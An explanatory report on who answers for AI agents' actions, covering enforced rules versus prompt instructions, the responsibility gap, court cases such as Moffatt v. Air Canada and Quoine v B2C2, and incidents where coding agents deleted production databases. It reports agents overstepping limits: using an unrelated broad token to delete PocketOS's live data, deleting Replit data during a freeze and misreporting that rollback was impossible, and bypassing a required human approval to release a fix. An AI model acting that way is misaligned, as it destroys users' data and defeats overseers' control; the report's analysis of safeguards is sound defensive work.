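# Accountability for AI agent actions: enforced rules, human oversight and the division of responsibility

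## The argument for combining enforced rules with human oversight

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, with some independence from human instruction. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts agents with chatbots and image generators, which produce content that a person then decides whether to use. An agent can plan a task and carry it out, so it may already have sent a message, deleted a record or moved money by the time anyone notices a mistake.

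Accountability for an AI agent's actions means that somebody has to explain them, correct them and bear the consequences. A common view is that software should enforce rules the agent cannot break, and people should deal with whatever the rules do not cover. A mild form of this view is probably right. It is harder to determine what enforced rules and human oversight each achieve, and that depends on how an agent's action comes about.

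### From a request to an effect

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a clerk asks it to pay the invoices due that week. The agent is ordinary software built around a language model. The software sends the model the clerk's request, along with standing instructions, the relevant documents and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which can include requests to use tools, such as opening an invoice, looking up a supplier or transferring £4,200 to an account. The software either refuses each request or carries it out by calling the accounting system or the bank. It then sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

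The model does not move money by itself. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces responsibility along this chain and places the decisive point in the software around the model, which it calls the "AI agent". However inappropriate the model's reply, this software determines whether and how to act on it. A rule or a person can therefore intervene before a proposed action takes effect. The paper also assigns final responsibility for using the chain at all to the "end user", but in a company that term covers several people who control and know very different things.

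| Role | In the invoice example | Controls | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the model or the agent product | One company trained the model (the model developer); another built the invoice product around it (the agent developer) | The model's general behaviour; the checks and records the product offers | How the system performed in tests, but little about this firm's suppliers |
| Deployer: puts the agent to use for its own purposes and grants it access | The furniture maker | Whether to use the agent, on which accounts and within what limits | Its suppliers and its finances, but little about how the model works |
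| Approver: authorises a deployment or a particular action | The finance director who agreed to introduce the agent; the supervisor who releases a large payment | Whether the deployment, or the payment, goes ahead | What the seller's documents, or the approval screen, happen to show |
| Operator: sets the task and runs the agent day to day | The clerk | The request and its wording; often a stop button | This week's invoices, and whatever the agent displays |

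One company may hold several of these roles. A bank that trains its own model and uses it to pay its own bills is both developer and deployer, and a freelancer who installs an agent on a laptop is deployer, approver and operator. Often, though, the roles are divided among several parties. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026. It describes agents that different contributors assemble from a base model, plug-ins, stored memory and other agents. A supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant event happened several tool calls earlier, and another company may hold the logs.

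### Causing harm, answering for it, paying for it

Now suppose a fraudster sends the furniture maker a forged invoice on a real supplier's letterhead, with a new bank account, and the agent pays it. The question of who is responsible has several meanings here. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes them using the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths. She is not morally responsible, but would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose. She also has role responsibility, which means the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tube for cracks.

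Causal responsibility for paying the forged invoice is widely shared. The model proposed the payment, the agent developer's software carried it out, the furniture maker supplied the bank access and the clerk started the run. Accountability is narrower, because it covers only those who have to explain the payment, put it right and bear the consequences. Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, is narrower still. The finance director, for example, may have to explain the payment to the board without owing anyone money. Liability can also arise without blame. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, but strict liability applies without proof of fault.

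### Instructions and enforced rules

The furniture maker could try to prevent the fraud with a prompt instruction, telling the agent in its standing instructions not to pay unfamiliar bank accounts, but the model may fail to follow it. With rule enforcement, the software between the model and the bank would refuse every transfer to an account outside an approved list, whatever text the model produces.

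The AI company Anthropic distinguishes written instructions from permission rules in the documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. It describes files of written instructions as context, "not enforced configuration", that shapes what the model attempts but does not change what the program allows. The program does enforce permission rules. A deny rule blocks a tool, an ask rule holds the action until a person confirms it, and an allow rule lets it through. The program checks them in that order, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

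Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the design of any such system to two questions: what the agent can touch, and when it must ask. The second question involves both parts of the common view, enforced rules and human oversight, because at an approval checkpoint software enforces the pause and a person decides whether the agent may proceed.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for combining enforced rules with human oversight runs as follows.

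1. An enforced rule makes an agent's conduct checkable and a breach traceable.
2. Rules cover only what somebody foresaw and could state.
3. Complex agents meet situations outside the rules, and can combine permitted steps into a harmful whole.
4. People must therefore decide what the rules leave open.
5. A person or a company must answer for the outcome, because sanctions do not work on the agent.

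The claim about checkability is the easiest to defend. Jenkins and colleagues write that accountability "presupposes a definition of a breach", and without explicit limits an organisation can neither measure compliance nor attribute a fault. IAPP's *Governing AI that actually listens* compares agents to employees, whom nobody would hold to account for exceeding an authority that nobody had defined. If the furniture maker asks its agent to be careful with large payments, nobody can say afterwards whether a £4,200 payment was a breach, whereas a £5,000 cap would make clear that it was not. Tracing a breach also requires an audit trail, a protected record from which an investigator can reconstruct what the agent did and who authorised it. Somebody has to design the software to keep that record, because a rule does not produce it.

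One limit on what rules can enforce is mathematical. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. A list of banned phrasings meets this condition. Idealised policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a program will do when it runs, do not meet it, and every filter for such a policy gets infinitely many outputs wrong. The theorem does not show how often errors occur in practice.

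Software that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. The furniture maker's bank software can therefore enforce any list of forbidden transfers. The firm's main difficulty is that it cannot list the transfers nobody has thought of, rather than any mathematical limit on enforcement. Sahota (2026) gives an everyday example from video refereeing in sport, where officials have the replay and apply the rule, but people still argue about the call.

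Harm is harder to foresee when it results from a combination of steps. Suppose an agent is allowed to update supplier records and to pay any supplier on record. A forged letter could lead it to change a supplier's bank details and later pay that supplier at the new account, and the rules would permit both steps. Kolt cites an example from earlier research in which an agent sends a permitted email that persuades a person to do something the rules forbid the agent to do. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes the general point that a harm can arise from the interaction of components rather than from any single one.

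Software can enforce rules about sequences of actions as well as single actions, so the firm could write a better rule, such as one that holds for two days any payment to an account whose details have just changed. But somebody has to think of the harmful combination first, and how likely that is depends on the agent. A careful engineer might work through most of the combinations for an agent with three tools and one bank account, but nobody could do so for an agent with a web browser and free access to a company's computers. The case for human judgement therefore weakens as the deployer narrows the agent's access, and least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its current task requires, reduces the amount of human oversight needed.

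For what remains, a person can oversee the agent at three points. A supervisor may approve a payment before it is sent, the clerk may monitor the run and interrupt it, or an auditor may review a sample at the end of the month. Approval can prevent a harm, and so can monitoring if the person is quick enough, but review can only correct the harm or establish who should answer for it. Review is therefore adequate for a badly worded draft, but much less so for money that has already left the country.

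The last step relies on Kolt's finding that the ordinary means of controlling a human agent, such as bonuses, fines, imprisonment and loss of reputation, presuppose interests that AI agents do not have by default. Building those interests in could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it served, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar philosophical argument, that blame has no point unless it can affect its target. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) gives the popular version, that the owner is at fault when a dog bites someone.

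Not everyone accepts this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends developing ways to hold an AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable where the AI could do significant harm. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, describes a proposal to give agents limited legal personhood so that they could make contracts and bear legal responsibility. It also reports the legal scholar Anat Lior's objection that the developer or maker should be responsible instead. An agent with legal personhood could compensate the furniture maker only if some person or company had provided it with assets, so personhood looks more like a way of arranging human liability than an alternative to it.

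### The responsibility gap

Even if somebody must answer, it may be unjust to pick anyone. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began from the principle that a person is responsible only for what that person could control, which takes knowledge of the facts and a real choice between alternatives. For ordinary machines the principle gives a neat division. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator, by running it to that specification, accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer answers. (Matthias's "operator" is whoever puts the machine to use, so the word covers the deployer too.)

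Machines that learn while in use upset this division. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. Society could give up the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

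*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to today's agents. The developer cannot predict what the agent will do, and neither can the user who wrote the prompt, because the agent may depart from it through error, misalignment or instructions planted by a third party. The argument does not fit these agents exactly, because the machines Matthias described changed their own rules during operation, whereas the model inside an agent typically stays fixed while it works. Much of the variation in the agent's behavior comes instead from the documents, messages and tool results it receives, and a deployer has some control over those.

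The main reply to the claim of a responsibility gap is that people chose to give the agent autonomy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this choice to that of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. Most people would hold the driver responsible even though he had no control during the seizure, because he knew the risk, weighed it and decided to drive. On this account, responsibility requires having helped cause the outcome, a considered decision and the relevant knowledge, but not control over events once they have begun. A firm that connects an agent to its bank account knows that the agent may pay the wrong person, even if the firm cannot predict when. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, notes that existing practices, such as strict liability, already hold people responsible for outcomes they could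 not control. She argues that the claim of a gap rests on false assumptions about how technology develops and what responsibility is.

The reply seems right for familiar kinds of harm, but the handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The reply also fits the clerk less well than the furniture maker, who chose to give the agent autonomy. The clerk found the agent already installed at work and may have had no say in how it was set up.

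Much of what people call a responsibility gap is what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible and it is hard to decide how much responsibility each bears. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crewman had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds responsibility in current agent systems "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable", and asks whether it should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation. That is a problem of dividing responsibility among several parties more than one of having nobody to hold responsible.

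### Two weak places

Even if the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias feared, the argument for combining enforced rules with human oversight has two weaknesses. We can judge how much they matter better from court rulings, incidents and working systems than from definitions.

One difficulty is that "enforce" has two meanings. Software that blocks a transfer enforces a rule on the agent. Kolt uses "enforcement" for the consequences that follow misconduct, such as termination, legal penalties or a damaged reputation, and only consequences of that kind make a person or company answer for what happened. A £5,000 cap can work flawlessly for a year without settling who bears the loss when a fraudulent transfer of £4,200 passes beneath it. Its record also doesn't show that £5,000 was the right figure, since Amer and colleagues stress that exact enforcement does not establish that a policy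 adequately captures safety. Unless a law, a contract or the firm's own procedures oblige whoever chose the figure to answer for it, the record shows only that the agent complied.

The other weak point is the human, whose involvement may be only nominal. Jenkins and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. A supervisor who releases large payments, for example, has the authority and the means to stop one. But if her screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, she can't see the most important fact, that the bank details changed yesterday. After two hundred requests in a day, she may not look for it either (approval fatigue).

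Adding more supervisors can remove the benefit of using a machine, a problem Matthias had already noticed. Discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, he remarked that if an expert could supervise every machine, nobody would need the machines. The furniture maker bought its agent so that people would not have to read every invoice. A supervisor would have to read them all to check the payments properly, and without those checks would be unlikely to stop the fraud, even with their name in the audit trail.

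## Air Canada's chatbot: the deploying company answers for its software

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked for a flight there from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot's answer wrongly stated that customers who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, where the policy excluded claims made after the trip.

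Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and was still exchanging emails with the airline the following February. An employee then conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not refund the difference. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small disputes quickly and informally, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot rather than an AI agent, since Moffatt bought the tickets without the software acting as the buyer, but the ruling dealt directly with whether a company can disown what its software does.

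Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to imply, in his words and not the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

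The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer. Its statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline replied that the correct policy was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website over another, or check them against each other. Air Canada also invoked the terms of its tariff but never produced them.

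Rivers wrote very little about what reasonable care would have involved. He made no finding on how the airline had tested the chatbot or whether anyone had compared its answers with the policy, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. He inferred carelessness more or less from the wrong answer and the lack of a good excuse for it. If other tribunals reason the same way, a deployer will struggle to show that it was careful once its chatbot has misled somebody, and negligence will come close to strict liability in practice.

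He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. He seems to have added the two fares up ten dollars short, so Moffatt was probably owed slightly more. The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. No court has to follow it, and Rivers decided it on documents alone, with no lawyer for Moffatt and an employee representing the airline. Business Law Today concludes that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but concedes that this was "not a court decision". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed tools. Even that may overstate how new the ruling was, because nobody established that this chatbot was more than a pre-programmed tool.

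### Instruments and electronic agents

Older American law supports the same result as this small claim. In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal. As a legal analysis on Mondaq explains, the principal must agree that the agent will act for it and under its control, and the agent must consent. Software cannot consent, so the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, a firm is in much the same position when its software malfunctions as when its delivery van does.

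Mondaq's analysis nevertheless predicts that courts will borrow the categories of agency law when they decide whether a deployer authorised what its AI agent did. A principal gives actual authority through instructions. For an AI agent, the evidence might be a command, a permission setting or the deployer's habit of letting it do a certain kind of task. Apparent authority exists when the way a principal has presented an agent leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards by knowingly keeping the benefit.

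Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example tells its agent, in a prompt instruction, never to order more than £5,000 of timber, and the agent orders £9,000. If the software is an instrument, the order is the firm's own. If courts treat the software like a legal agent, the software exceeded its actual authority, but the supplier can still hold the firm to the order if the supplier reasonably believed that the agent could place it. The two approaches differ mainly where the supplier should have known that the agent lacked authority. An enforced cap would prevent the dispute by blocking the order before it reached the supplier.

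Legislation deals with contracts more directly. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that applies only where the parties have agreed to deal electronically. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted it. *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version provides that the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent. The furniture maker therefore can't escape the timber order merely by showing that nobody at the firm had read it.

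### A sale at 250 times the market price

The right outcome is harder to determine when software makes a contract that no sensible person would have made, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of the standing offers on it through a program that based them on prices at other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped making offers. Over the next six days the remaining offers ran down. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

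The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software ran with minimal human intervention. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the software, had programmed it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when it found too few other offers to calculate a price, while the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

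Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it, or in some circumstances should have known it and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he wrote the code that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he set that price to exploit such a mistake. They would also have counted anything that he or whoever ran the software learned before the trades.

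Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he had not foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine. The majority also thought that the buyers' mistake concerned how the exchange would work rather than the terms of the contracts. Quoine lost on breach of contract. The parties had chosen to trade without the right to review a contract before it bound them, which this report calls an approval checkpoint, and the majority refused to give them "another last look" afterwards.

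Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He considered the answer obvious, since Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades because B2C2 could return the bitcoin without harm to itself or any third party.

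The majority tied its test to deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. A court can trace such a program's price back to a line of code and ask why somebody wrote it. An agent built on a language model may offer different prices in the same situation, possibly without anyone having chosen any of them. It is also unclear who counts as the programmer, because the model developer, the agent developer, the deployer and the operator all shape what the agent does. They may all know that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, but possibly none of them had this particular mistake in mind. The trial judge anticipated some of this difficulty and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

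Parts of the test would still work. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, points out that many agent systems combine a model that plans unpredictably with deterministic parts, such as access controls. A court could still ask why somebody set a price limit at a particular figure, or whether an operator saw the agent making absurd offers and let it continue. But where the price came from the model, Lord Mance's test seems easier to apply, because it does not depend on how the software works. Its results would be less certain, though. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly an error, but reasonable traders might disagree about one that is 30 per cent too high, and neither side would know whether the bargain stood until a court had decided.

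### When the claimant sues the supplier

Moffatt sued the company that deployed the software, whereas Derek Mobley sued a supplier, Workday, which sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

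Workday argued that American discrimination law binds employers, and that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument and let part of the case proceed. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), relies on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes an employer's agent. An employer that hands a traditional function such as rejecting applicants to an outside company makes that company its agent, whether the company does the work with people or with software. The agent here is Workday itself, which matters because software can't pay damages. Mondaq's summary blurs this distinction by describing the court as having treated Workday's *tools* as capable of being the employer's agent.

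Lin gave two examples to show when a software vendor acts as an employer's agent. In the first, an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. In the second, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and unless the law reached the vendor, nobody would be. On this reasoning, a supplier's exposure to liability grows with the share of the decision its product makes, which is a problem for companies that market their AI agents as autonomous.

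Lin was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever their intent. Workday denies the allegations. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* quotes a statement in which the company maintains that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control". Whether that is true depends partly on human oversight, specifically whether a recruiter looked at an application before the rejection went out. The night-time emails suggest that sometimes nobody did, but they are far from proof.

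In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed the age claims against Workday to go forward on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under Californian law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026), she held that Workday would be directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable.

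The applicants have since asked the court to certify a class. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the same three lawyers, reports the applicants' evidence that Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected figure by more than 18 standard deviations. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap, but with so many applications even a modest difference in rates could produce it, and it does not show that Workday's tools were the cause. *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they could not show the tools had been used on all of them in the same way. At that point no court had found that the tools discriminated against anyone.

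### Dividing the loss

No judge in these cases treated software as a party that could owe money, and since January 2026 a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It is still unsettled how the companies behind the software should share a loss, partly because each claimant sued only one company. Air Canada never suggested that a supplier should contribute, and the employers who rejected Mobley are not defendants.

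Companies can agree by contract in advance how to divide responsibility, which IMDA's working group considered effective. But a contract ordinarily binds only those who sign it. If an outside firm built Air Canada's chatbot and promised that its answers would be accurate, the airline might recover its $812 from that firm, but Moffatt could not ordinarily have enforced the promise. Where no contract settles the matter, according to IMDA's paper, it may be unclear how much blame each company deserves even when all the facts are known, and cost or trade secrecy may keep the facts from coming out. Nobody would pay for an expert examination of a chatbot over $812, so the rulings that divide losses between companies will probably come from much larger claims.

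## Coding agents that deleted production databases: written rules without enforcement

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. PocketOS is a small business that provides software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Three other companies were involved. Cursor provided the agent, Anthropic made the model it ran on, Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data. The Guardian reported the case on 29 April. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion.

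The agent was doing what Crane calls a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent used it to send a single deletion command to Railway's API, which lets other programs control the service. The volume held the production data. Railway's software required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

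The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the people who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the database, but the payment system was still billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

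Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirming that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Although Crane had publicly alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, the repair did not begin for most of two days. Railway could restore the data, but its customer had no dependable way to reach someone who could do it.

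### What the written rules covered

Crane had paid for Anthropic's flagship model and given the agent explicit safety rules. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. These included never guessing and never running destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them.

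This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that earlier studies have found agents acting sycophantically. A user who has just lost a database is therefore likely to get an apology. IMDA also warns that a model's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached a decision.

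Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so a program that enforced the git rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion. The rule against guessing is too vague for any program to enforce. Crane rightly describes such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing", but software would also have needed a better rule to enforce, such as one refusing every deletion in production. IMDA cites the case as one in which an agent deleted a database "despite safeguards", but many of those safeguards were only written instructions.

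Railway's API did enforce a rule that afternoon. It required a valid token with the authority to delete the volume, and the agent had one. Cursor's program may also have been able to stop the command. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, users have to approve any terminal command the agent proposes, unless they have switched that requirement off. Cursor also tells customers never to use a mode called "Run Everything", which skips all safety checks.

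Crane does not say which setting PocketOS used, which is the most important gap in his account. Somebody may have approved the command without understanding it, or the settings may have let it run without anyone seeing it. Cursor's check may also have failed, as Crane says one did in December 2025, when an employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent's actions. Each possibility would make a different party responsible.

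### Replit's code freeze

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had lost a database in a similar way while trying out an agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' software. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

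The freeze seems to have been an instruction in the prompt, not a software setting. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that the user had told the agent not to touch anything. If software had enforced the freeze, the agent could not have written to the database until Lemkin lifted it. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The stored earlier state was an enforced safeguard, and it worked even though the agent was wrong about it.

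Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that such a deletion should never be possible. He announced that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on a test version would have no connection to the live data. He also promised a mode in which a customer could plan with the agent without letting it change any code. That mode would make the freeze a fixed limit instead of a request, and Singapore's governance framework for agents also ranks fixed limits above requests. Replit could make both changes by itself because it controlled the agent and the platform. In the PocketOS case, Cursor controlled the agent and Railway controlled the storage, and neither could see how the customer had connected them.

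### Which controls would have worked

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but this didn't protect it because the agent, while working in one, found a token that gave access to both. A token with narrower access might have prevented the deletion, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether one was available. Crane maintains that Railway tokens could not be limited by environment, resource or type of operation. He is wrong about environments, since Railway's *Public API Reference* described a project token that works only in a single environment months before the incident. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Crane's token had the widest access available, and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

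Crane has the stronger argument on operations. If the domains belonged to his live service, he needed a token for the production environment, and that token would probably still have let the agent delete the production volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion.

Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and he suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name would have done little to stop the agent, which had already supplied the volume's ID in its command. Approval by text message or email would have worked if the agent had no access to the phone or the inbox.

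The simplest remedy was to delay deletion. When a customer deleted a volume by hand on Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case of a mistake, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway knew about the difference before PocketOS lost its data. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API bypassed the safeguard. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions now had the same 48-hour delay. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so that delay would have given him ample time to recover the data.

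Railway says it made the change because a human hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool". That is probably true on average, but the customer who lost data on 13 April wrote in the first person about choosing the wrong volume, which suggests a human made that mistake. A delay protects against mistakes by both people and agents, and nobody has to predict what an agent will do.

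Even so, if an agent empties a database without deleting its volume, a delay on deleting volumes does nothing, and only a separate copy helps. Railway warned on its documentation page *Backups* that wiping a volume also deletes all its backups, so customers who wanted independent copies had to keep them elsewhere. A nightly copy with another company would have reduced PocketOS's apparent loss from three months of bookings to one day, though it would not have prevented the deletion. Railway did keep "disaster backups" at another site, but nobody at PocketOS seems to have known this.

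These controls are still necessary with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5, a later model than the one PocketOS used, had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

### An approver nobody could reach

A rule that a person must approve an action needs enforcement too. IMDA recounts a real case in which an agent fixed a fault in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to authorise every such change, but he was off work in a different time zone. The agent found a way around the approval requirement and released the fix.

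The example came up in IMDA's working group to show that guardrails may not fully solve the problem. It also suggests, more narrowly, that this checkpoint did not cover every way the agent could release code. A company can close those gaps by giving the agent no power to release code or alter the check. A good fix may then have to wait until morning, and a company that cannot accept that delay needs a second approver.

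genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, describes an arrangement of this kind at a former employer, from before generative AI. A program required an engineer other than the author to approve each change. If a team had not installed that program, a later check blocked any release that broke the rule until someone corrected the problem or an accountable executive agreed to take responsibility for the consequences. The executive's option matters because it provides an exception for emergencies and ensures that a named person answers for using it.

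### Who should answer for the lost data

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both Cursor and Crane as deployers in the PocketOS case. In this report, Cursor is the agent developer and PocketOS is the deployer. The parties in these roles controlled quite different things.

| Party | Controlled | Knew, or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | How readily the model searches for credentials and takes destructive steps | That models can fail to follow instructions, but nothing about PocketOS's tokens |
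| Cursor, agent developer | The agent's standing instructions, its approval prompts and their default settings | That some customers let commands run without approval |
| Railway, infrastructure supplier | What each token could do, and whether a customer could undo a deletion | That the API skipped the 48-hour delay |
| PocketOS, deployer | Which tokens lay within the agent's reach, how the agent was set up, and any independent backups | The published limits of Railway's tokens and backups |
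| The person running the agent, operator | The task and, if approval was switched on, each command | Whatever the agent displayed |

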